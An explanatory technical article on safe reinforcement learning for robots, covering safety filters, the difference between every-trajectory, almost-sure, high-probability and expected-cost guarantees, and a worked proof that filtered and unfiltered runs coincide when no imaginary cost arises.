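# Safety guarantees for learned policies: on every trajectory or only in expectation

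## Policies, trajectories and safety filters

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, now usually a neural network, to control something by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. This suits games and simulators better than real machines, where an error may cause a collision. Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of the field that adds safety constraints during training, afterwards, or both.

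Safety guarantees for learned policies vary in strength. Some cover every run a robot could make, while others cover only the average over many runs, so individual runs may still end in a crash. *Learn With Imagination* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves a guarantee that covers every run for robots that learn with a safety filter, which checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces dangerous ones. If the filter replaces no actions during a run, the robot will follow the same path from the same start with the filter switched off.

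### The parts of a run

A state describes the system at one moment in enough detail that knowing its earlier history would not help predict what comes next. A car's state, for example, has to include its speed as well as its position. An action is whatever the controller can set at each step, such as a steering angle or a motor torque. The policy, written π, maps a state to an action, or to a probability distribution from which the controller draws one. Starting in state s₀, the controller applies action a₀, the system moves to s₁, the controller applies a₁, and so on until the episode ends. The sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … is a trajectory.

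In a simple example, a robot moves along a straight line, and its state is its position s. At each step it takes an action a between −3 and 3, which moves it to s + a. Positions up to 10 are safe, and past 10 there is a drop.

Each step also yields a reward, such as the ground the robot has gained, and may carry a cost, a separate number for something the designer wants to limit. Here the cost could be 1 for every step the robot spends beyond 10 and 0 otherwise. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026), the agent maximises the reward and must keep the cost under a threshold. The standard model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), usually with a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the probability of each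 next state depends only on the present state and action. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, where "expected" means an average over all possible runs, weighted by their probability.

How many possible runs there are depends on where chance enters. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* makes this visible by writing the probability of a trajectory as a product, which (leaving out a factor for random rewards) begins

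p₀(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

In *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the factor p₀ stands for the starting state, π for the policy and P for the world, and each can be random or fixed independently of the others. The line robot's world is fixed, because moving 2 from position 8 always takes it to 10, though on ice it might not. If its policy tosses a coin at every step to choose between moving 1 and moving 2, ten steps allow 1,024 different trajectories from a single starting point, compared with one for a policy that always moves 1. A policy can also be random in training and fixed in use. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy that draws its actions at random, which helps it to explore, and then runs the robot on the average of the distribution.

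### Safe now and already doomed

The safe set contains the states that currently violate no constraint. It can be described by a safety index, a function φ of the state that is zero or negative when the state is safe. For the line robot, φ(s) = s − 10, so position 8 is safe (index −2) and position 11 is unsafe (index 1).

For most machines, checking the present state is not enough. Suppose a car is driving towards a wall just past position 10. At each step the driver can cut the speed by at most 1, and the car then moves forward by its new speed. At position 8 with speed 3, the car has not hit anything, but even full braking takes it to 10 at speed 2 and then through the wall to 11 at speed 1. From position 7 at the same speed, full braking would take it to 9 and then to 10, where it would stop. At speed 5, it can stop in time only from position 0 or earlier.

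Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, make the same point with a drone that has not hit an obstacle but is flying at it too fast to turn away. They reserve the term "safe set" for states from which the system can avoid failure indefinitely. Sun and colleagues use it for the states that the designer permits. This section follows their usage, so the stricter notion needs its own name.

An invariant safe set is a set of safe states from each of which at least one available action leads to another state in the set. The definition looks only one step ahead, but it covers the whole future because each such action leads to a state where another is available. When transitions are random, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) requires that every state the action could lead to be in the set.

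Finding some invariant safe set is usually easy. Hsu and colleagues point out that a robot standing still in an empty spot among fixed obstacles has one. A robot that only stands still is of little use, so the goal is to find the largest such set, whose shape depends on the dynamics. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) compute it for a small vehicle on a race track. The set shrinks inward from the track's edges as the speed rises, because a faster vehicle needs more room to stop or turn.

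Sun and colleagues include speed in the index. They take the required distance from an obstacle minus the actual distance, and add weighted terms for how quickly that difference is growing. A robot moving quickly toward an obstacle then gets a positive index while it still has room to brake.

Wang and colleagues distinguish control invariance, where every state in a set has an action that keeps the system inside, from forward invariance, where the actions a given policy takes keep the system inside. The line robot's safe set, all positions up to 10, is already control invariant because the robot has no momentum and can always stay put by choosing a = 0. The set is not forward invariant under a policy that always moves 3, since that policy takes the robot from 8 to 11.

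### How a projection filter works

A safety filter closes the gap between the action that exists and the action that the policy picks. Say the robot stands at 8.

1. The policy proposes an action, a = 3.
2. The filter works out where this would lead, position 11, and tests the result: φ(11) = 1, which is above zero, so the proposal fails.
3. The filter looks for the safe action nearest to the proposal. At 8 the safe actions run from −3 to 2, and the nearest to 3 is 2.
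4. The robot carries out 2 and arrives at 10.

If the policy had proposed 1, the test would have given φ(9) = −1 and the filter would have let the action through. For any starting position up to 10, the executed action is the smaller of a and 10 − s. The filter takes its name from "projection", the mathematical term for replacing a point with the nearest point of a set. An intervention is a step at which the filter changes the proposed action. A filtered run is a run of the policy with the filter in place, and an unfiltered run is a run of the same policy without it.

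The Implicit Safe Set Algorithm, the filter that Sun and colleagues use, follows this pattern with a slightly more general test. If the current state is safe, the next state's index must be zero or lower. If the current state is unsafe, the index must fall by at least a fixed amount η, or to zero if that is a smaller drop.

They also describe their filter as deterministic, meaning that the same state and proposal always produce the same executed action. The policy that makes the proposals may still be random, so proposals can vary from run to run, but the filter adds no randomness. A projection is deterministic whenever there is a single nearest safe action. If an obstacle straight ahead can be passed equally well on the left or the right, the filter needs a fixed rule for breaking ties.

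Some filters add randomness. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) describes one that rejects an unsafe action and resamples from the policy until it draws an action that a learned estimate classifies as safe. Two runs that reach the same state and first propose the same action can then take different actions.

### The main families

Filters differ in how they recognise danger and in what they put in place of a bad proposal.

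- Shields, which Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought into reinforcement learning, enforce a specification in temporal logic (a formal language for requirements about the order of events), either by listing the safe actions beforehand or by correcting the chosen one.
- Control barrier functions assign each state a number h that is zero or positive inside an invariant safe set, and the filter picks the action nearest to the proposal that keeps h from falling too fast.
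- Predictive filters simulate ahead and pass a proposal only if some continuation, such as full braking, would still bring the system safely to a state where it can remain.
- Reachability filters rest on an advance computation of the largest invariant safe set, and switch to a fallback policy when a proposal would take the system out of it.

The choice of filter matters even when the robot moves on a line. In this example, the robot starts at s = 8 and the policy proposes a = 3 at every step. The barrier filter uses h(s) = 10 − s and the rule in Yang and colleagues that h after a step must be at least ρ times h before it. With ρ = ½, the robot may use up at most half of its remaining room in each step. The reachability filter uses the fallback a = −3, which moves the robot furthest from the drop.

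| Filter | Positions visited | Leaves a proposal of 3 unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Projection onto s + a ≤ 10 | 8, 10, 10, 10 | up to position 7 |
| Control barrier function, ρ = ½ | 8, 9, 9.5, 9.75 | up to position 4 |
| Switch to fallback | 8, 5, 8, 5 | up to position 7 |

The back-and-forth in the bottom row is a simple example of the "chatter" that Wang and colleagues warn of when a task controller keeps pushing a switching filter towards the boundary. The right-hand column shows a simple case of the "filter-inactive set", the states in which the filter leaves the policy's action unchanged. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) uses this set to compare three predictive designs. A filter can intervene even when no accident is close. At position 5, for example, the barrier filter reduces a proposed action of 3, although position 8 is safe. The projection filter intervenes only when the proposed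 action would take the system out of the largest invariant safe set, so it is "perfect" in Hsu and colleagues' sense.

Most existing safety filters are all-or-nothing, though smoother designs are possible, according to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026). These filters either pass the policy's proposed action unchanged or replace it with another action or a projection.

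### Training with the filter and running without it

Every filter of this kind must predict where an action leads before the system takes it. On the line, this prediction requires only simple addition. For a walking robot, it may require a physics simulator or a learned model, and often solving an optimisation problem at every control step.

A simulator is available during simulated training but may not be in deployment. Sun and colleagues assume that the filter can query a model of the dynamics only during training, reasoning that accessing a digital twin, a detailed simulated copy of the real environment, takes too many resources in deployment. Yang and colleagues also filter in simulation and leave the filter out on the physical robot. Their humanoid robots have little spare computing power, tight deadlines for each control step, and noisy sensors that give an inaccurate estimate of the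 state.

The guarantee applies to the filtered action. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that the policy on its own does not inherit it. Ordinary training behind a filter may hide this problem from the learning algorithm, which treats the filter as part of the environment. At position 8, proposals of 2 and 3 both take the line robot to 10 and earn the same reward for ground gained, so the reward does not favour the safe proposal over the unsafe one. A policy that has learned to propose 3 everywhere visits 5, 8, 10 and 10 with the filter, but 5, 8, 11 and 14 without it.

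## Four strengths of safety guarantee

A policy that visits 5, 8, 11 and 14 without its filter is unsafe because it goes over the drop on every run from that start. When chance affects the outcome, some runs of a policy may go over while others stop short, so "safe" needs a definition that covers all the runs together. The four common definitions are based on whether a run ever enters an unsafe state and on its total cost C, the sum of the costs at all its steps.

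| Guarantee | Formula |
|---|---|
| Every trajectory | φ(sₜ) ≤ 0 at every step t of every possible run |
| Almost sure | P(φ(sₜ) > 0 for some t) = 0 |
| High probability | P(φ(sₜ) > 0 for some t) ≤ δ, with δ above zero |
| In expectation | E[C] ≤ d |

P is the probability and E the average over all possible runs. The designer chooses the tolerated failure probability δ and the budget d.

The line robot starts at position 0, and its coin-tossing policy moves it by 1 or 2 at each step. Each step beyond position 10 again incurs a cost of 1.

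In five steps the robot can get no further than 10. All 32 possible runs are safe, so the guarantee holds on every trajectory even though the policy is random.

There are 64 equally likely six-step runs, and the robot passes 10 in the seven runs where at least five of its moves are 2s. The probability of a violation is 7/64, or about 0.11. The policy therefore has a high-probability guarantee with δ = 0.15 but not with δ = 0.1.

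Over seven steps, 64 of the 128 runs end past 10. Fourteen of those were already past 10 after six steps, so they each have a cost of 2, and the mean cost is (64 + 14)/128, or about 0.61. The policy meets a budget of 1 in expectation even though half of its runs go over the drop.

A more contrived policy can be safe almost surely but not on every trajectory. Suppose the robot stands at 8 and draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1. It moves 3 if the number is exactly 0.5 and 2 otherwise, then stops. The robot can go over the drop, but the probability that it does is zero.

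### Which guarantee implies which

- Every trajectory implies almost sure. If no possible run violates the constraint, the violating runs have total probability zero. The robot that draws a number shows that the converse fails. It does hold when every possible run has a positive probability, as with a fixed number of coin tosses, because then a single violating run would already push the total above zero.
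- Almost sure implies high probability, since zero is below any δ. The six-step walk is a counterexample to the converse.
- Almost sure implies in expectation, for any budget, provided that safe steps cost nothing. Only violating runs then have a cost, and runs of total probability zero add nothing to the mean. The seven-step walk meets a budget of 1 without being almost surely safe.
- High probability does not imply in expectation. A policy that violates the constraint in 1% of runs, at a cost of 10,000 each time, has a mean cost of 100. If no run can cost more than some maximum M, the mean is at most δ × M, so the implication returns for budgets of that size or larger.
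- In expectation does not imply high probability. A policy that costs exactly 1 in every run meets a budget of 1 and violates the constraint with certainty.

These differences largely disappear when nothing is random, because there is only one possible run and the probability of a violation is either 0 or 1. Bounding that probability by any δ below 1 therefore guarantees safety on every trajectory. If each unsafe step counts as 1 toward the budget, any budget below 1 gives the same guarantee, but a budget of 25 still allows 25 unsafe steps.

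### What a mean cost leaves open

Suppose one policy has a cost of 1 in every episode, and another has a cost of 100 in one episode out of a hundred and 0 in the rest. Both have a mean cost of 1, so a guarantee in expectation cannot distinguish them. A high-probability guarantee with δ = 0.05 accepts only the second policy, which violates the constraint in 1% of episodes. If the designer can tolerate brief violations but wants to rule out episodes with a cost of 50 or more, only the first is acceptable. Which policy is safer depends on what a unit of cost represents. For example, a scratched bumper once per trip might be tolerable, but a hundred seconds on the wrong side of the road would not be.

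Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that the usual constraint treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. They propose measuring the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps in a run, which distinguishes ten brief violations from one that lasts ten steps. Like the usual constraint, however, their metric is an expected value.

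The same pattern appears in experiments. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) trained policies on simulated robots with a cost limit of zero, and reported both the mean cost and the share of episodes without any violation. On a swimming robot with a speed limit, a method called CUP had a mean cost of 0.14 with 90% of episodes free of violations, while SB-TRPO had a mean cost of 0.87 with 98% free of violations. That averages out to about 1.4 per violating episode for CUP and over 40 for SB-TRPO. Results varied widely between training runs, so these numbers are weak evidence about which method is better, but they show that ranking policies by mean cost and by frequency of violation can give opposite answers.

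Safety Gym is a common test bed in which simulated robots drive to goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced it in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It reports a cost at each step and leaves the choice of constraint and threshold to its users. In their own experiments, they required the mean undiscounted total cost per episode to stay within a budget of d = 25. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and each unsafe step has a cost of 1, so this budget allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode.

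A policy can use up that budget by taking 25 unsafe steps in every episode, or by being unsafe at all 1,000 steps in 2.5% of episodes and safe in the rest.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) released *Safety-Gymnasium*, a successor to the original suite with more robots and tasks, and *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives 25 as the successor's native limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), however, describes thresholds as typically set for each task according to its difficulty. When its experiments used a limit of 20 for every task, rewards in the box-pushing and button-pressing tasks fell to near zero for all four methods. This suggests that the limits reflect what current methods can meet while still doing the task. Nobody seems to have derived them from a tolerable accident rate.

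Robots that meet such a budget can still differ considerably in how often they violate the constraint. In the hardest version of the task where a simple robot drives to goals, SB-TRPO averaged a cost of 18 and an older method, TRPO-Lagrangian, averaged 17. Both would meet a limit of 25, but SB-TRPO violated the constraint in 32% of episodes and TRPO-Lagrangian in 21%.

### Two bridges from averages to probabilities

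Markov's inequality turns a bound on the mean into a bound on the probability of a large cost. For a cost that is never negative and any positive level a,

P(C ≥ a) ≤ E[C] / a.

Runs with C ≥ a contribute at least a × P(C ≥ a) to the mean cost, and the remaining runs contribute zero or more. So E[C] ≥ a × P(C ≥ a), and dividing by a gives P(C ≥ a) ≤ E[C]/a.

If the mean cost is 25, Markov's inequality implies that at most 2.5% of episodes can have a cost of 1,000 or more, and at most 25% can have a cost of 100 or more. For a cost of 1 or more, the bound is 25, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The mean alone cannot give a tighter bound than 2.5% in the first case, because the policy that is unsafe throughout one episode in forty reaches it exactly. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the designer would have to lower the budget from 25 to 0.01 for the inequality to guarantee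 a violation probability of at most 1%. With a budget of zero, the probability of any positive cost is zero, so the guarantee in expectation becomes an almost-sure one. Wagner and colleagues build on this special case.

The second bridge changes the cost instead of the budget. Let the cost be 1 at the step where a run first enters an unsafe state and 0 at every other step. A run's total is then 1 if it violates the constraint and 0 if it does not, so

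E[C] = 1 × P(violation) + 0 × P(no violation) = P(violation).

In the seven-step walk, this cost has a mean of exactly 0.5, which is the share of runs that go over the drop. The cost per unsafe step had a mean of 0.61. Limiting the mean of the new cost to δ gives a high-probability guarantee with the same δ, so an algorithm built for expected costs can target a violation probability without modification. The drawback is that the new cost is the same for a brief slip and a long stay over the drop.

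*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents SAILR, a method that trains a policy with an intervention rule in place and then runs it without the rule. The paper assumes that the system can never leave the unsafe set once it has entered, as when a two-legged robot falls over. It splits that set into an entry state, which has a cost of 1, and a final state, which has a cost of 0 and lasts for the rest of the run. It then requires the expected cost to stay at or below δ.

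Their expected cost is discounted, however, so a violation at step t counts as γᵗ instead of 1. With γ = 0.99, a fall at step 500 counts as about 0.007, so a policy that falls at that step in every run would satisfy the constraint with δ = 0.01. Dividing δ by γᴴ gives an upper bound on the ordinary probability of a fall in the first H steps, because each fall in that period counts for at least γᴴ. With δ = 1%, the bound is 2.7% for 100 steps. For 1,000 steps, it is far above 1 and therefore uninformative.

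### Per step and per run

A failure probability also needs a unit of time. Suppose the line robot stands at position 10 on ice, and at each step it has a 0.0001 chance of sliding over the edge, independent of the other steps. The chance that it survives T steps is 0.9999 multiplied by itself T times, so

P(violation within T steps) = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ᵀ.

If each step independently has a 99.99% chance of being safe, the chance of at least one violation is 9.5% over 1,000 steps and 63% over 10,000. A controller that acts fifty times a second takes 10,000 steps in 200 seconds. A claim of "99.99% safe" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether the percentage is of steps or of whole trajectories.

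The chance that a run fails depends on how failures at different steps are related, as well as on the chance of failure per step. If one run in ten thousand is unsafe at every step and all other runs are safe throughout, the chance of failure is 0.0001 both per step and per run. If each run instead fails at exactly one of its 10,000 steps, with every step equally likely, the chance per step is again 0.0001 but every run fails. Without knowing how failures cluster, one can only bound the chance per run using Boole's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. A designer who wants at most 1% of 10,000-step runs to fail can therefore meet that target by keeping the chance of failure at each step to at most one in a million, however the failures are related.

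If the probability of a violation is zero at every step, these probabilities sum to zero over the run, so the whole run is almost surely safe.

A constraint that applies at each step can still hold only in expectation. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a constraint on the whole episode, which limits the expected discounted cost to d, with an "instantaneous" constraint, which limits the expected cost at each step to ε. If ε = (1 − γ)d, the second implies the first, because ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ) = d. The converse fails, since a policy can exceed ε at one step and still keep the episode's total within d. The per-step constraint is therefore stricter, but it can still allow frequent unsafe steps. With d = 25 and γ = 0.99, ε is 0.25, so if an unsafe step costs 1 and a safe step costs 0, the policy may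 have a 25% chance of being unsafe at every step.

A stated probability may describe the accuracy of a model rather than the frequency of bad runs. Zhao and colleagues describe RL-CBF, a filter that combines a control barrier function with a statistical model of the unknown part of the dynamics. Its safety depends on the model's error bars containing the true dynamics, and δ is the chance that they don't. If they don't, the filter may misjudge the same situation on every run, so a δ of 1% can mean a 1% chance that most runs are bad rather than one bad run in a hundred.

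### How the field's formulations relate

Papers on safe reinforcement learning rarely use the four names above, and different papers may pair the same algorithm with different constraints. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) collected seven common constraints in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* and examined which ones could replace others. The table lists them with the survey's numbering, where c is the cost at a step and ξ is the threshold.

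| Problem | Constraint | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ξ | Expectation, whole run |
| 2 | Problem 1, with c = 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere | Expectation, whole run |
| 3 | P(sₜ unsafe for some t) ≤ ξ | High probability, whole run |
| 4 | E[c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ξₜ for each t | Expectation, each step |
| 5 | P(Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ) = 1 | Almost sure, whole run |
| 6 | P(c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ) = 1 for each t | Almost sure, each step |
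| 7 | Problem 6, with a threshold ξₜ that varies over time | Almost sure, each step |

Problem 5 guarantees a lenient constraint with probability one. The constraint is a budget that allows some unsafe steps, so with ξ = 25 and no discounting, every run may contain 25 of them. "Almost surely" describes the share of runs on which the constraint holds, not how strict the constraint is.

Problem 3 is hard to solve directly, so researchers often solve the undiscounted version of problem 2 instead. By Boole's inequality, the probability of entering an unsafe state at some step is at most the sum of the probabilities at each step, which is the expected number of unsafe steps. Any policy that keeps the expected number below ξ therefore keeps the probability below ξ. The survey calls this a conservative approximation because it excludes some policies that satisfy problem 3. With ξ = 0.55, for example,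 it excludes the seven-step walk, which has a violation probability of 0.5 but an expected 0.61 unsafe steps.

Wachi and colleagues also prove that problem 4 can replace problems 1 and 2, and that problem 7 can replace problems 5 and 6. They keep a running balance that starts at ξ. After each step, they subtract that step's cost and divide the result by γ. The total cost stays within ξ exactly when each step's cost is no more than the balance before that step, so one constraint on the whole run becomes a constraint at each step.

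In expectation, the equivalence holds only if the thresholds depend on the policy. For example, a two-step task might have a budget of 1 and no discounting. One policy has expected costs of 1 and then 0, another has 0 and then 1, and both meet the budget. Fixed thresholds that admit both policies must be at least 1 at each step, so they would also admit a policy with an expected cost of 1 at both steps, which exceeds the budget. The proof avoids this by setting each threshold to the average budget the policy has left, so a designer cannot write down the thresholds before knowing the policy.

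The survey connects problems 1 to 4 with each other and problems 5 to 7 with each other, but it does not connect the two groups. Problem 5 does imply problem 1 when the cost and threshold are the same, because if almost every run has a cost of at most ξ, the mean cost is also at most ξ. The converse fails for the policy that has a cost of 100 in one episode out of a hundred. Wachi and colleagues note that almost-sure constraints usually bring more safety and less reward, and they say the choice depends on the application.

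### What "zero violation" can mean

"Zero violation" can refer to very different guarantees. The survey lists *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai et al., 2022) under problem 1, which constrains expected cost. Zero violation there means that the expected cost does not exceed the threshold, though the cost of a single run still may.

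Elsewhere, "zero violation" describes an experimental result or a goal. Zhao and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues' Unrolling Safety Layer reached zero violations at individual states in several benchmarks after training converged. They add that a formal guarantee would need a perfect estimate of future cost, which is hard to prove. *AutoCost* (2023) has "Zero-violation Reinforcement Learning" in its subtitle, but Zhao and colleagues list it in their overview as having no theoretical guarantee.

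A policy can show no failures in testing and still carry a fair amount of risk. One that fails in 3% of its runs has about a one in twenty chance of completing a hundred test runs without a failure.

The strictest guarantee is what Zhao and colleagues call state-wise safety, which requires the cost of every transition in a run to stay below a fixed limit. When that limit is zero, this is the every-trajectory guarantee. They distinguish methods that meet it throughout training from methods that meet it only after the policy has converged. A robot trained with the second kind of method may crash many times before its policy converges.

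## The proof that filtered and unfiltered runs coincide

A safety filter can prevent every crash during training, but crashes are also the experience from which a reinforcement learning algorithm would normally learn what to avoid. Sun and colleagues see this as a dilemma. Their algorithm, S-3PO (Safe Set Guided State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization), calculates where each action the policy proposes would have led without the filter and assigns an "imaginary cost" to the dangerous ones. Their Lemma 5 uses this cost to show when a policy can run safely without the filter.

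### How filtering hides danger from the learner

When the filter replaces the line robot's 3 with 2 at position 8, the learning algorithm can store either action as training data. Either way, the data shows the robot arriving at 10, not at 11, where 3 would have taken it. For on-policy algorithms, which learn only from what the current policy does, *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) requires storing the proposed action, so the unsafe 3 gets the credit for the safe arrival. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic, the network that estimates how much reward an action will bring, on the executed action. The critic then learns what 2 does but nothing about what 3 would have done.

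*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example from a game in which two snakes compete for apples. During learning, the shielded agents outperformed the unshielded one. When the trained agents ran without a shield, the one that had trained unshielded did best, even though some of the others had received a reward of −100 whenever the shield blocked an action. A possible cause is that the shield blocks actions that could lead to a collision several steps later, which makes it harder for the agent to connect the penalty with the danger.

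*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) warns that training with such a monitor always carries a risk that the agent will come to depend on it. This does not always happen. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) gradually phased out their shield, and the agents kept the better performance they had reached with it. However, trained agents sometimes acted unsafely without a shield.

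A common remedy is to penalise the policy when the filter intervenes. Sun and colleagues describe one earlier method that subtracts a constant from the reward at every intervention and another that subtracts more for larger corrections. In *HULK* (2026), which trains humanoid robots to walk while handling objects with force, the reward falls as the gap between the proposed and filtered joint positions grows. The robots then run without the filter and without its ideal guarantee. A penalty can make interventions rarer, but it does not by itself establish when the filter has become unnecessary. Lemma 5 gives a criterion for that.

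### The filter's test

S-3PO uses the Implicit Safe Set Algorithm (ISSA) as its filter. *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and Liu, 2022) introduced ISSA for controllers that act almost continuously, and *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2024) extended it to controllers with longer time steps. ISSA needs only a function f(s, a) that returns the next state, not the robot's equations of motion. A simulator or a learned neural network can provide this function.

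ISSA accepts an action a in state s if

φ(f(s, a)) ≤ max{φ(s) − η, 0}.

From a safe state, φ(s) is at most 0, so the bound on the right is 0. From an unsafe state, η is the required drop in the index. If something had pushed the line robot to position 12, where the index is 2, and η were 1, the filter would accept only actions that brought the robot to 11 or lower. The proof of Lemma 5 starts from a safe state, so it needs only the bound of 0.

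If the proposal fails, the filter looks for the nearest replacement a*, the one that minimises ‖a* − a‖² subject to

φ(f(s, a*)) ≤ max{φ(s) − η, 0}.

Sun and colleagues print a in this constraint where they mean a*. As printed, the constraint would test the rejected proposal again instead of the replacement the filter is considering. The 2024 paper by Zhao and colleagues applies the constraint to the replacement.

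Since f is a black box, ISSA has to find the boundary between safe and unsafe actions by trial. It starts at the rejected proposal and moves away in several directions, doubling its step each time, until it reaches an action that passes. It then repeatedly halves the interval between the last failure and the first success until it is shorter than a chosen tolerance, and keeps the action that passes. Of the actions it kept, it picks the one closest to the proposal.

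If every direction fails, ISSA tries a grid of actions, making the grid finer until an action passes, and then searches along the line between that action and the proposal. The action it returns always passes the test, though it may be slightly further from the proposal than the nearest safe action. This is enough for the proof, which does not require the replacement to be the nearest.

The search can succeed only if some action passes. Zhao and colleagues ensure this, under assumptions about the robot and its obstacles, through the design of the index. In its simplest form, their index for avoiding an obstacle is

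φ = σ + d_min − d − k × ḋ,

where d is the distance to the obstacle, d_min is the smallest distance allowed, σ is a margin, and ḋ is the rate at which the distance changes, which is negative when the robot approaches. The weight k decides how early a fast approach counts as unsafe. For a controller that acts almost continuously, their condition on k simplifies to

k ≥ top speed / strongest braking.

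The right side is the time the robot needs to stop from top speed. A robot with a top speed of 2 metres per second that can brake at 4 metres per second squared needs a k of at least half a second.

### The imaginary cost

For a proposal a and the action a* that the robot carries out, the imaginary cost is

Δφ = φ(f(s, a)) − φ(f(s, a*)).

If the filter does not change the proposal, then a* = a and the cost is zero. At position 8, where the filter replaces 3 with 2, the cost is φ(11) − φ(10) = 1 − 0 = 1. The robot never visits 11. During training, S-3PO queries the model for both outcomes and stores the difference with the rest of the step's data.

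On the line, the imaginary cost equals the size of the correction, because moving one unit further raises the index by one. For most robots the two differ. A five-degree steering correction shifts a vehicle's next position ten times as far at 20 metres per second as it does at 2, so the same correction can affect safety a lot at one speed and hardly at all at the other. A constant penalty ignores both the size of the correction and its effect, whereas the imaginary cost measures the effect in the units the filter uses to measure safety.

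### What Lemma 5 states

Take one policy and one starting state s₀ with φ(s₀) ≤ 0. Lemma 5 states that the following are equivalent:

- In the filtered run, Δφ ≤ 0 at every step.
- In the unfiltered run, φ ≤ 0 at every step.

If either statement is true, the two runs are identical.

The index can be positive even when the robot can still stop in time. Suppose the robot with the half-second k has a minimum distance of 1 metre and a margin σ of 0.1. At 1.8 metres from an obstacle and approaching at 2 metres per second, its index is 0.1 + 1 − 1.8 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.3. It needs half a metre to stop, so it can stop 1.3 metres from the obstacle. A policy that always brakes this late never comes closer than the minimum distance, yet its unfiltered run is a violation under Lemma 5, and the filter would intervene.

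### Every intervention has a positive cost

Sun and colleagues observe that Δφ is positive only when the filter acts, and they conclude that if Δφ is never positive, the filter never acts. This conclusion needs the converse of their observation, that Δφ is positive whenever the filter acts. The observation alone allows the filter to act while Δφ is not positive.

The converse is true for ISSA, and a short argument completes the proof. Write b for the bound max{φ(s) − η, 0}. If the filter acts, the proposal a has failed the test, so φ(f(s, a)) > b. The replacement a* has passed it, so φ(f(s, a*)) ≤ b. The index after the rejected action is therefore strictly higher than the index after its replacement, and

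Δφ = φ(f(s, a)) − φ(f(s, a*)) > 0.

It also follows that ISSA's imaginary cost, Δφ, is zero when the filter keeps the proposed action and positive when the filter changes it. For this filter, Δφ ≤ 0 at every step if and only if there are no interventions.

The argument relies on the filter replacing only actions that fail its test. Suppose a different filter also limited every move of the line robot to 2 in either direction, and the policy proposed −3 at position 9, 0 at 7, 2 at 6 and 3 at 8. Starting from 9, the filtered robot moves back by only 2 and then stays at 7. Its imaginary cost is φ(6) − φ(7) = −4 − (−3) = −1 at the first step and 0 afterwards. The unfiltered robot moves from 9 to 6, then to 8, and then over the drop to 11. With this filter, Δφ is still positive only when the filter acts, so the published observation holds, but the filtered run has no positive imaginary cost even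 though the unfiltered run is unsafe.

### From zero imaginary cost to a safe unfiltered run

Both directions of the proof use induction, which shows that a claim holds at the start and that, if it holds at one step, it holds at the next. They assume that the same state always leads to the same next proposal. This is true of a deterministic policy, and of a random policy if both runs use the same random draws.

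Suppose that Δφ ≤ 0 throughout the filtered run. By the argument above, the filter never acts. We will prove that at every step t, the two runs are in the same state sₜ and φ(sₜ) ≤ 0.

1. At step 0, both runs are in s₀, which is safe by assumption.
2. Suppose both runs are in the same safe state sₜ at step t. The policy proposes the same action aₜ in each.
3. The filtered robot carries out aₜ because the filter does not act, and the unfiltered robot always carries out its proposal. Both therefore move to sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ).
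4. The filter accepted aₜ, so φ(sₜ₊₁) ≤ max{φ(sₜ) − η, 0}. Since φ(sₜ) ≤ 0, the right side is 0 and sₜ₊₁ is safe.

The claim therefore holds at step t + 1, and so at every step of the run.

### From a safe unfiltered run to zero imaginary cost

For the other direction, the published proof starts with an unfiltered run that is safe and would never trigger the filter. The second condition is unnecessary because it follows from the first.

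Suppose that φ ≤ 0 throughout the unfiltered run. Both runs start in s₀. If both are in sₜ at step t, the policy proposes the same action aₜ in each. The unfiltered robot carries it out and reaches f(sₜ, aₜ), where φ ≤ 0 by assumption. The filter's bound at sₜ is 0 because sₜ is a safe state, so the proposal passes the test and the filter leaves it unchanged. The filtered robot therefore moves to the same state with an imaginary cost of 0. By induction, the two runs are identical and the filtered run never has a positive imaginary cost.

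### The line robot from position 7

In the first row of the table, the policy proposes 1 at positions 7 and 8, and 0.5 at position 9. The other rows show a policy that proposes 2 at every position, first for two steps and then for four.

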